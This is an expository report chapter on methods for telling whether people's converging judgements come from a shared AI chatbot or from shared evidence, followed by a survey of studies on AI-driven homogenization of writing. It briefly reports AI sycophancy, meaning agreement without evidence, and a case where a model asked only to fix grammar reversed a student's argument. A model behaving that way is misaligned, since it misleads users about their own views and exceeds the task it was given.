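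## How to tell a shared source from shared evidence

When credit officers' estimates of loan defaults converge, the cause may be the chatbot they share or the repayment data they all read. Statisticians call this an identification problem because both causes would produce the same pattern in the estimates. Collecting more estimates of the same kind therefore won't show which cause is responsible.

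### Why the judgements alone can't settle it

Evidence alone can bring people's beliefs very close together. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on what is possible, and both keep seeing the same evidence and updating by the rules of probability, their forecasts almost surely converge, however far apart they began. Suppose two loan officers don't talk to each other or to a chatbot. One expects 2% of loans to default and the other expects 9%, and each is about as sure as if she had already seen 100 loans. Both then see the records of 1,000 more loans, of which 50 defaulted. Their estimates become 52/1,100 and 59/1,100, or 4.7% and 5.4%, so the gap shrinks from 7 percentage points to 0.6.

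An officer's response to evidence is also hard to distinguish from her response to colleagues. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993, because someone who sees a person and her mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which causes which. Suppose new repayment data arrive and every officer's estimate rises by one point. The data alone may have moved each officer by the full point, or they may have moved her by only half a point while she also gave half weight to the change in her colleagues' average. The average would then rise by 0.5/(1 − 0.5), which is also one point. The chatbot complicates this further because it may have absorbed the same data, in which case its answers move too.

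Robert Aumann published a theorem in 1976 showing that if people start with the same assumptions and honestly exchange their updated probabilities for a claim until everyone knows everyone else's, they must end up agreeing, whether or not the claim is true. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) infer from this that agreement among AI agents built on the same model is close to worthless as evidence unless something else supports it. They present this as a design principle because the theorem doesn't strictly cover such agents.

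The bank needs more information to separate the two causes. It could base a different test on each of these: the date the evidence arrived, the answers people got wrong, the chatbot's own answers, a change in access to the chatbot, and the eventual default rate.

### Timing

If the officers' views change mainly when evidence arrives, they are probably learning, but if their views also change in months without news, something else is influencing them. Three proposals from 2026 offer ways to quantify this for AI agents, whose beliefs and citations a program can log at every step. An organization would have to adapt these methods for people.

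Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, combine a measure of dispersion with a measure of shared evidence. Take the question of whether defaults will exceed 5% next year. Their dispersion measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

JS = H(average belief) − average of H(each belief)

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a belief of 50% and falls to 0 as the belief approaches certainty. If two officers put the probability at 20% and 80%, JS is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If they later say 60% and 70%, it is below 0.01. The other measure is overlap:

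overlap = documents that both officers cite / documents that at least one of them cites

Chang and Geng treat a fall in JS as healthy if overlap rises. If overlap falls too, they treat it as a sign of sycophancy, meaning agreement without evidence. Their main experiments cover other parts of the method and include no results for this pair of measures.

With a shared assistant, both readings can be wrong. Officers who ask the same chatbot may well get the same three documents to cite, which raises their overlap and makes their convergence look healthy. Two officers might also reach the same view from separate evidence, one from branch reports and the other from an industry survey. Their agreement would set off the alarm, even though it is stronger evidence because their errors are more independent. The bank could guard against the chatbot's citations by counting only the documents that officers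 list with their private first judgements. Separate evidence is harder to handle because someone has to read it and decide whether it supports the conclusion.

A measure in *TRACE*, which proposes a standard record of how AI agents reach decisions, needs only the dates of evidence. Chang and Chang's warranted convergence ratio is

ratio = movement in periods with new evidence / all movement

Suppose the officers' average probability moves by 5, 5, 20, 5 and 5 points over five months, and new repayment data arrive in the third. Of the 40 points of movement, 20 came in the month with new data, so the ratio is 0.5. Movements up and down both count as positive, so random fluctuation lowers the ratio even if nobody's view has really changed. In a busy organization, the ratio is more likely to be too high. If a relevant document arrives every month, however trivial, all movement counts as warranted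 and the ratio is 1, regardless of the chatbot's influence. The ratio therefore suits questions on which evidence is rare and easy to date.

Chang and Chang also propose giving the recorded evidence, and nothing else, to a judge who took no part in the discussion. This is probably the easiest of their measures to use with people. If outside analysts read the file without an assistant and expect defaults of 4%, while the bank's officers agree on 6%, the file doesn't explain the officers' agreement. Another measure is whether the verdict changes when a decisive piece of evidence is removed. People can't forget a report on demand, so the bank would have to give different versions of the file to different analysts. Chang and Chang offer *TRACE* as a design and leave its evaluation to future work.

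Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, compare how often beliefs change with and without new evidence:

Evidence Sensitivity Index = share of evidence periods with an update − share of no-evidence periods with an update

This index has been used to score how well AI agents keep track of one simulated user's beliefs over 10 to 50 conversations. The bank could adapt it by counting the officers who revise their estimates each quarter. If 60% revise in quarters with new data and 25% in quarters without, the index is the difference, 0.35, but the 25% is more useful for detecting drift.

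The index can miss a large change in belief if it happens slowly, because it counts a change as an update only above a threshold, which Myakala and colleagues set at 0.15 for beliefs scored from −1 to 1. A belief that moves by 0.05 in each of ten conversations shifts by 0.5 in total without registering an update. The bank could compare measurements taken further apart, so that slow drift has time to exceed the threshold. *BeliefShift* also includes a Drift Coherence Score, but its formula gives the best possible score whenever the user's true belief doesn't change at all, however much the agent's estimate of it moves.

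When evidence reaches people through the chatbot, no measure based on dates can separate the chatbot's influence from that of the evidence. If new repayment data arrive on Monday and twenty officers read the same faulty chatbot summary of the data on Tuesday, the shift in their views will look like a response to the data, although the summary's errors caused it.

### Shared errors

A faulty summary leaves a trace because the officers repeat its mistakes. Teachers use the same idea to catch copying in exams, where they suspect two pupils who share odd wrong answers but not two who share right ones.

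*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a formula for databases and websites that copy from one another. In its example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. One source copies from another, and a third copies from it with a few errors of its own, so a majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong. The three related sources share several false entries, and the other two share only true ones. A vote that leaves out the copies gets four scientists right.

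Dong and colleagues' formula uses three numbers: how often an independent answer is wrong, how many wrong answers are possible, and how often a copier copies. Suppose two officers answer factual questions, each is wrong 20% of the time, and every question has five equally likely wrong answers. Suppose also that, if the officers are dependent, there is a 50% chance on each question that copying gives them the same answer.

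| Result on one question | Probability if independent | Probability if half copied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72 | 1.125 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.2²/5 = 0.008 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104 | 13 |
| Different answers | 0.352 | 0.5 × 0.352 = 0.176 | 0.5 |

A shared wrong answer is 13 times as likely with copying as without it, while a shared right answer is only about 1.1 times as likely. Suppose the officers answer twenty questions and agree on sixteen. Each of the four disagreements contributes a ratio of 0.5. If all sixteen shared answers are right, the ratios multiply to 1.125¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.41, which is weak evidence against copying. If two of the sixteen are wrong, the rate of agreement is the same, but the product is 1.125¹⁴ × 13² × 0.5⁴, or about 55, which is strong evidence for copying.

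The formula can still detect officers who share a chatbot, even though they don't copy from each other. Dong and colleagues note that two sources that copy from a third also share many wrong answers, and their algorithms remained accurate in simulations that included a hidden common source. If the chatbot is wrong as often as the officers, a one-in-two chance that both follow it means each follows it on about 71% of questions. A more accurate chatbot produces fewer shared wrong answers. If it is wrong only 5% of the time and the officers follow it just as often, a shared wrong answer is only about three times more likely than it would be without the chatbot.

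The test fails where people and models already make the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of the officers' errors fall on one tempting wrong answer, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four. Independent officers then share a wrong answer on 2.6% of questions instead of 0.8%, and a bank that still used the ratio of 13 would often mistake a common misconception for copying. Dong and colleagues extended their model to allow for uneven wrong answers. But if a chatbot trained on the profession's reports gives the same tempting answer, the bank can't tell from the shared mistake where the officers got it. A bank with records from before the chatbot arrived could measure how often its officers shared mistakes then. It could also focus on mistakes that the chatbot makes but unaided officers rarely make.

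A shared mistake might also come from a misprint in the repayment data, so the bank would have to check whether the mistake appears in the documents or only in the chatbot's answers. Someone also has to know which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues avoid this requirement by alternately estimating the true answers and the copying, using the latest estimate of each to update the other. But if most of the bank follows the chatbot, this method may treat the chatbot's answer as true just because most people give it.

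Numerical forecasts rarely match exactly, so the correlation between their errors, r, takes the place of shared wrong answers. Chang and Chang recommend estimating r on claims with known answers, then reporting the effective number of judgements instead of the headcount.

### Pull toward the assistant's answer

If the bank keeps logs of the chatbot's answers, it can check whether officers moved toward them. One way is to fit the regression

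change in view = a + b × (assistant's answer − earlier view) + c × (evidence − earlier view) + error

Here "evidence" means the estimate that the new evidence best supports, or the actual outcome once it is known. The coefficient b measures the pull toward the chatbot's answer. If an officer simply blends that answer into her own estimate, b equals the weight she gives the chatbot.

The regression works only if the chatbot and the evidence sometimes disagree. Suppose an officer expects 4% of loans to default, the new data imply 3%, and the chatbot's estimate is 6%. If she raises her estimate to 5%, the data can't be the reason. But if the data and the chatbot both point to 6%, her revision can't show which one influenced her, and more revisions of the same kind wouldn't help.

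Ordinary noise can also look like pull. Suppose the officers' settled opinions have a variance of 1, and each answer they give includes a random slip with variance 0.25. The bank asks the same question twice, and in between the officers get no news and don't consult the chatbot. An officer whose first answer was unusually high probably made an upward slip, so her second answer tends to be lower. If the bank regresses the changes in the officers' answers on the distance from their first answers to a single chatbot answer, it will still find a pull of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. With many questions, the bank can enter the chatbot's answer and the officer's earlier view as separate terms. The noise then distorts mainly the coefficient on the earlier view.

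Economists have met a similar difficulty when testing whether forecasters herd, or shift their forecasts toward the consensus. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt analysed forecasts for nine currencies from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. When they regressed revisions on the gap between each forecast and the current consensus, the results indicated herding in 86% of cases. The figure fell to 44% when they used an older consensus. On the same data, a regression of forecast errors found herding in about 18% of cases, and neither herding nor its opposite in 51%. They conclude that differing views, noise and overreaction explain the forecasts better than herding does. A bank that ran only the pull test could easily report an influence that isn't there.

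### Breaks when access changes

An outage or a new model version changes the chatbot's influence on a known date. If the officers' views change direction on that date, slower causes such as training or office culture become less plausible. The usual regression is

judgement = a + b × time + c × (1 after the change, 0 before) + d × (time since the change) + error

where c measures a sudden jump and d measures a kink, meaning a change in the trend.

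The opinion-dynamics models suggest checking whether beliefs move back during an outage of the assistant. In the earlier example of an assistant that edits memos, an outage of one round would undo 30% of the 0.064 shift, so beliefs would move back by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each answer contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bank would need about 430 pairs of answers, each with one from before the outage and one from the end of it, for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level. Twenty officers would each have to answer more than twenty questions both times, assuming the noise in different answers is unrelated.

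If a new version instead lowered the neutral point from 0.7 to 0.5, the edited memos would drop by 0.04 at once. The memo writers' beliefs would fall by 0.028 in the next round and then keep falling. So a change of version should cause a jump in the documents but only a change of slope in beliefs, and a bank that looked only for a jump in beliefs might miss it. Even if the bank finds no break in either, the chatbot could still be the cause, because beliefs can keep drifting after people stop using it.

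Other changes can coincide with the break. A vendor may release a new version in the same week that the bank runs a training course, and during an outage some officers will probably switch to a rival chatbot that gives similar answers. Searching for breaks after the fact is also risky, because an analyst who tests every week of the year at the 5% level should expect two or three apparent breaks by chance.

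Random assignment avoids most of these problems. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes randomized experiments on Estimize, an open website for forecasting company earnings, to find out what users would forecast if they worked independently. A bank could choose at random which officers lose access to the chatbot for a month. But comparing the two groups could still miss influence that reaches officers through their colleagues' memos.

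### Outcomes

Agreement based on good information should last and make the group more accurate, while agreement based on a shared error should disappear once the real default rate is known. To tell the two apart, the bank has to check the accuracy of the group's average as well as each officer's accuracy, as the example of the twenty officers showed.

Research on financial analysts offers a more refined version. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a herding test that remains valid when analysts have correlated information. Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, explain its logic step by step. An honest forecast should prove too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the consensus was. Suppose an analyst privately expects 8%, sees a consensus of 5%, and publishes 7%. She has shifted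 her forecast downward, so it should prove too high less than half the time. The test statistic is

S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that prove too high + share of below-consensus forecasts that prove too low)

A value of 0.5 indicates honest forecasts. Lower values indicate herding, and higher values indicate anti-herding, in which forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus. If the two shares are 40% and 42%, S is 0.41.

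A surprise that affects everyone doesn't distort S. If a recession pushes defaults above most forecasts, perhaps only 20% of the above-consensus forecasts will be too high, but 80% of the below-consensus forecasts will be too low, and S is still 0.5. The same property makes drift harder to detect, because a chatbot that raises every officer's estimate by two points also changes the two shares in opposite directions, so S may hardly move.

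The level of S can mislead in another way. In the example of the twenty officers, if errors follow a normal distribution, S is about 0.93 without the chatbot and about 0.64 when everyone gives it a weight of 0.8. Both values suggest anti-herding, even though the officers' effective number of judgements is only 1.2 in the second case. This happens because the officers report noisy estimates without allowing for the noise, so an estimate far above the average is usually too high. The fall from 0.93 to 0.64 does reflect the chatbot's influence, so a bank that used S should compare its current value with the bank's own past values.

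The bank could also adapt Allayioti and Garratt's error regression by replacing the consensus with the chatbot's answer:

outcome − forecast = a + ρ × (forecast − assistant's answer) + error

If ρ is positive, forecasts lie too close to the chatbot's answer. For an officer who gives the chatbot the weight that maximizes her own accuracy, 0.8, ρ is exactly 0, so testing the officers one at a time would not detect the problem. For the average of all twenty officers, ρ is about 3.2, so when the average lies one point above the chatbot's answer, the outcome tends to lie another 3.2 points above the average. The bank should therefore run this regression on the average, although this gives only one observation per question.

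Economists still disagree about whether analysts herd, and the answer seems to depend on the test. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, as did Pierdzioch and colleagues in more than 20,000 forecasts of housing starts. But Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices react more strongly to revisions that move away from the consensus, and concluded that analysts herd when they recommend stocks. *Do financial analysts herd?* also finds an incentive to herd, using a test based on how dispersion changes with the number of forecasters. A bank that tried several tests and reported whichever gave a clear result could probably support either conclusion, so it should choose its tests before looking at the data. Even evidence that analysts anti-herd should give the bank little reassurance, because analysts publish under their own names and can gain from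 standing out, while an officer who follows a chatbot does so in private.

Asking officers for ranges as well as single figures may help to distinguish herding from counting evidence twice. In the model in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, experts who herd report forecasts whose centres are too similar and whose spreads are too wide. In the model where an assistant leads people to count evidence twice, they become too confident, so their ranges should be too narrow.

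Outcomes can't show how a belief arose. If the chatbot moves every officer's estimate to 6% without new evidence and 6% of loans then default, the officers' beliefs have drifted, but this test won't detect it. Outcomes can also take years to arrive. Because all twenty officers face the same default rate, one bad year counts as one observation rather than twenty, and a few bad years may just be bad luck.

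### What each test needs

A bank would benefit from combining tests that fail in different situations. If an accurate chatbot moves opinion on a control question, officers may share no mistakes, but the timing test can detect the movement. When officers repeat a faulty summary of new data, their opinions shift at the expected time, but their shared mistakes reveal the common source.

| Test | What the organization needs | Rival explanation it helps to exclude | What could still mislead |
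|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Repeated judgements, a dated record of evidence, and control questions | People learned from new evidence | Colleagues' influence; evidence that arrives through the assistant |
| Shared errors | Questions with known answers, and a baseline from people without the assistant | People reached the same correct answers independently | Common misconceptions; mistakes in shared documents |
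| Pull | Private first judgements, logs of the assistant's answers, and an estimate of what the evidence supports | People moved toward the evidence or toward each other | Noise in first judgements; an assistant that agrees with the evidence |
| Breaks | Judgements before and after a dated change in access or version | Slow causes such as training, hiring or office culture | Other events on the same date; use of rival assistants |
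| Outcomes | Recorded forecasts and many resolved questions | Agreement came from information that made the group more accurate | Bad luck; an assistant that happened to be right |

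## Writing studies: experiments and document archives

Most tests for a shared source need judgements that people recorded on known dates, and few organizations have them. Every organization has documents, though. A bank, for example, keeps years of credit memos. If the memos have become more alike since the chatbot arrived, that is not enough to conclude that the officers now think alike. Researchers have also mostly studied text, because essays are easier to collect than beliefs. They have shown that people who write with the same assistant tend to produce more similar text, but few writing studies have measured whether those people also hold more similar views.

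### Wording, ideas and positions

Take three one-line memos:

- Loan defaults will rise next year because unemployment is rising.
- Loan defaults will fall next year because unemployment is falling.
- More borrowers are going to stop paying, since jobs are disappearing.

Rouge-L, a common measure of wording, is the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the texts. The first and third memos agree with each other, and the second contradicts them both. But the first and second score 0.8 because they share eight of their ten words, while the first and third share no words and score 0.

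Comparing ideas requires more complex methods. A language model can turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when the directions match exactly. Embeddings depend heavily on subject matter, so the first two memos would probably still have similar embeddings. Some researchers instead have a model summarize each text as a few key points, group the points that match, and count the distinct points.

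To compare positions, someone has to read each text and decide whether it argues for a claim, against it, or neither. Researchers now often use language models for this too. Position is the level closest to a judgement, and writing studies seem to measure it least.

### The first experiments

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short opinion essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Writers could press a key to get five suggested continuations from the model. They accepted suggestions about 70% of the time, and each model supplied roughly a third of the characters in the essays written with it.

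Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to about seven key points and compared them with those of other essays on the same topic. Average similarity, measured by Rouge-L, was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase, about 8%, was statistically significant. With one setting of their clustering method, the share of distinct key points fell from 94% to 88%.

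The two models contributed similar amounts of text, but only the tuned one, InstructGPT, made the essays more alike. So a bank could not infer how far its memos had converged just from the share that came from a chatbot. The added similarity came from the text that InstructGPT supplied, while the sentences that writers typed themselves stayed as varied as before. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the writers' own thinking had converged, although about fifteen minutes per essay left little time for that.

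In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to one idea raised a story's novelty rating by 5.4%, and access to five by 8.1%, with the largest gains among the least creative writers.

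The stories also became more similar, by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five, on a scale from 0 to 100. These increases are larger than they look because embeddings give high, closely spaced scores even to texts written independently. When Doshi and Hauser compared stories written without AI with AI ideas the writers had never seen, the average score was about 83. Scores between pairs of unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, and the increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. For the same reason, raw similarity scores from different studies can't be compared.

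Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, since each writer benefits from the assistant while the stories as a group become more similar. The twenty credit officers faced a similar conflict between their individual accuracy and the accuracy of their average. But a short story doesn't commit its author to any claim about the world, so more similar stories are very weak evidence of more similar beliefs.

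### How large the effect is, and whether it lasts

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people who worked with generative AI to people who worked without it, and found a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports it as d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, the average AI-assisted work resembles its peers more than about 63% of unassisted works resemble theirs.

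An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger loss of diversity, about 0.86 standard deviations. It covered 28 studies and 8,214 participants, but only six observations from four studies concerned diversity. The newer estimate deserves more weight because it is based on ten times as many effect sizes.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects on tasks that constrain the answer. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives finding ways to improve public transport as an example of a constrained task and listing creative uses for a paperclip as an example of an open-ended one. Most questions an organization decides are more like the transport task. The effect at work may therefore be larger than the pooled average, but the meta-analysis covers ideas,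 designs and creative writing, not default forecasts.

Their abstract also suggests that homogenization may persist after people stop using AI. According to Dolan, the evidence comes from a few studies that gave participants new tasks after their first session with the assistant, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call it preliminary. One such study, *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), followed 61 students through a seven-day experiment and tested them again after thirty days. The students' creative boost disappeared when they no longer had ChatGPT, but their work remained more alike. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also tested participants without assistance after assisted rounds, and compared a model that gives solutions with one that coaches.

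These follow-up tasks are better evidence of what people think than the larger body of experiments, because an assisted essay mixes the writer's ideas with the model's, while an essay she writes alone a month later contains only what she has kept. However, sixty-one students is a small sample for a claim about lasting change, and the similarity that persisted was in creative work, so it could reflect writing habits as easily as opinions.

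### When an assistant changes the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and measured the positions they took. They randomly chose 55 of the participants to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use as they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people without access. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher than in the group without access.

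The assistant may not have made these writers neutral. The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else. That suggests the essays did not match their opinions. Access to the assistant was assigned at random, but the writers chose how much to use it. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness has more reason to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 writers who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this selection problem, but the 69% comes from the heavy users alone.

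To remove this choice from the comparison, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions were small and moved the essays in many directions in embedding space, while all three models made larger revisions that moved the essays in the same direction, into a region that none of the human essays occupied. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary. On a version of the Jensen–Shannon measure applied to word counts, most students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.48.

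Telling a model to correct only the grammar did not reliably protect the meaning. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh their cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America must wait only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit roughly kept the student's conclusion but reversed the reason for it, so a reader would misunderstand what the student thought. Abdulhai and colleagues show such reversals through examples, so it is hard to say how common they are.

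This resembles the editing step in the opinion-dynamics model of an assistant that polishes memos.

### Reviewers who hand their reviews to AI

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied peer reviews at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts papers largely based on written reviews and scores. ICLR forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but a commercial detector classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one by an AI system.

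The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. These scores, taken from the results, differ by 0.3, or about 7%, though the abstract describes the difference as a full point. The human and AI reviewers also applied different standards. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity and 58% more likely to criticize it. AI reviewers were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

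Both reviews in a pair concern the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain the gap, but differences between reviewers could. A reviewer who breaks the rules to save time may be less engaged with the subject, and perhaps would have been more generous anyway. The detector also makes some mistakes, and a language model sorted the reviews by criterion.

If 21% of reviews are 0.3 points too high, the overall average rises by only 0.06. The change in criteria may matter more, because authors will learn to write for them. The reviews also become less independent. If each paper has four reviewers, and each independently has a 21% chance of using AI to write the review, about one paper in five will receive at least two AI reviews. If the models behind those reviews make the same mistakes, the committee has fewer independent judgements than it thinks.

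A conference's decisions are official positions, and the text of reviews can shift them even if no reviewer has changed her mind about what makes a good paper. The committee acts on that text, so it matters little here that the text misrepresents the reviewer's views.

### The prompt and the number of assistants

How much an assistant homogenizes text depends on what people ask of it. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three prompts. Adding the originals and a set of essays written by the model alone gave 6,875 texts. GPT-5 then scored every essay three times on several features, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how the variance between essays changed from the originals.

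| Feature | "Please improve" | Detailed advice on structure | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connection between parts | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The first row shows an extreme case of convergence. Before rewriting, the third of the essays with the weakest connections averaged 2.09 and the strongest third averaged 3.49. After rewriting with a simple request for improvement, the two groups averaged 4.07 and 4.12. In the third row, the same model working on the same essays either cut the variance by about half or nearly doubled it, depending on the prompt.

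A firm that gives everyone the same prompt template might thus choose how alike its documents become, at least in some respects. But no student used an assistant in this study. Despite its title, it measures how a model rewrites essays and can't show what happens to a student's thinking. GPT-5 may also favour the style of a closely related model, and an average score near 4 on a five-point scale leaves little room for higher scores. For the bank, the largest effect in the table is perhaps the least worrying, since it concerns how paragraphs connect rather than what a memo recommends.

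*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second assistant helps. Participants wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, spending about five minutes on each. One group had no AI, a second had either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and a third had both at once, in complementary roles. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other focused on logic and evidence. After exclusions, the analysis included 247 of the 419 recruits.

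The average similarity of ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and the group with two assistants scored almost the same as the group without AI. However, the direct difference between one assistant and two was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.065). The group with two assistants also had two models, two roles and more advice to read, so if the benefit is real, it could come from any of these. More of its members also reported feeling overwhelmed or confused.

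Members of the single-assistant group were randomly assigned either Claude or GPT-5.2. Kumar and colleagues measured similarity across the whole group and found that ideas still converged, which fits the suspicion that different companies' models can act as one shared assistant. The assistants gave comments of at most fifty words and did not offer text to paste in, so writers had to work the ideas into their writing themselves. This brings the result a little closer to evidence about belief than the one with InstructGPT.

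### Archives of real writing

Experiments last minutes or days, but an organization worried about drift cares about changes over years. Archives cover that span and hold writing that mattered to its authors. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. After the release, the words became more varied, but the ideas became less so, both within each essay and between essays. The same group found the same pattern in controlled experiments when people used AI. Readers still judged the newer essays more creative, apparently because of their richer vocabulary. An admissions office that monitored only vocabulary would have seen variety increase and missed that the ideas were becoming less varied.

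Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined all 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The proceedings contain 14,262 papers and 115 million words. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, a measure of vocabulary adjusted for text length rose by 19%, the largest rise over any such interval in the conference's history. Papers also used longer words and became harder to read, but on most measures they did not become more alike.

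The most direct measure of convergence was shared phrasing. For each year, Kosch and colleagues repeatedly drew 25 papers at random and measured the share of four-word phrases that occurred in at least two of them. This share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for about a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. AI is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the rise started three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT widely and ended in the year when use was probably highest.

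Writing style can change a good deal in a short time without becoming uniform, as it did in CHI papers around 2024. A classifier that saw only function words, such as "of", "while" and "across", scored 0.86 at telling papers from before 2024 apart from later ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The same method scored only 0.58 with the boundary set at 2014.

Using the phrase measure, Kosch and colleagues at first found a decline in shared phrasing. The decline turned out to come from the publisher's permission notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020 but in only 6% of papers from 2019. Bank memos are full of such boilerplate, and a compliance department could easily cause a jump in measured similarity by rewriting the standard disclaimer.

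Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, looked for convergence in the traces that an author's native language leaves in their English writing. They trained two models to predict which of eight language groups a research abstract came from, counting American and British English separately. Random guessing would be right one time in eight.

| Abstracts published | First model correct | Second model correct |
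|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 73% | 72% |
| 2016–2022 | 65% | 63% |
| 2023–2025 | 63% | 59% |

Both models got worse over time, but the statistically significant drop came before chatbots, in the years when machine translation improved. The further drop after 2022 could be chance, and it varied by language. Japanese authors became much harder to recognize, while Chinese authors did not. If Utami and Sasano had compared only abstracts up to 2015 with those since 2023, they could easily have attributed the whole decline to language models.

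The study also had three models rewrite the abstracts. Recognition fell by much more than it had between periods, which suggests that heavy AI editing could remove many of the remaining traces. The paper treats this drop as an upper limit, since real authors edit selectively. The samples were small (50 abstracts per language and period), and the language labels were estimated from names and affiliations.

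#### Changes that look like convergence

The writing in an archive can change because its authors or their topics change. During the years that matter most, CHI nearly tripled in size, many of its papers took up AI as a subject, and new authors brought their own habits. Kosch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track individual authors through this period.

The same problem affects positions. Suppose a bank's retail team recommends approval in 80% of its memos and its corporate team in 40%. If each team writes half the memos, the overall approval rate is 60%. If the retail team grows until it writes three quarters of them, the rate rises to 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. The bank could correct for this by comparing each team with its own past, or better, by following the same people on the same type of question. Even then, a phrase that spreads through an office after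 a popular training course will look much like one that spread from a chatbot.

### Estimating AI use from marker words

Archives can at least help estimate how much of an organization's text has passed through an assistant. Some words, most famously "delve", became far more common in scientific writing after 2022. According to Kosch and colleagues, Kobak and colleagues measured this increase across millions of biomedical abstracts, and Liang and colleagues estimated that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024.

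The arithmetic is simple in its basic form. Let p be the share of human-written memos that contain the marker word, q the share of AI-edited memos that contain it, and a the share of all memos that an AI has edited. The share of memos with the word is then

observed share = (1 − a) · p + a · q

so that

a = (observed share − p) / (q − p)

If the word used to appear in 1% of memos, appears in 11% of AI-edited ones, and now appears in 3% overall, then a = (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 20%. The method can't identify which memos the AI edited, but the estimate doesn't require that. The bank can calculate p from its memos from before 2022 and estimate q by having its own chatbot edit some of them.

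Both numbers change over time. At CHI, "delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. The fall is unlikely to mean that researchers gave up AI, because vendors retrain their models and authors delete words that have become notorious. Kosch and colleagues cite a study by Geng and Trotta in which several markers dropped sharply in early 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI. Other words lasted longer. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years. Of 17 published markers, 11 had more than doubled at CHI by 2024, but only 6 still showed a doubling in 2026.

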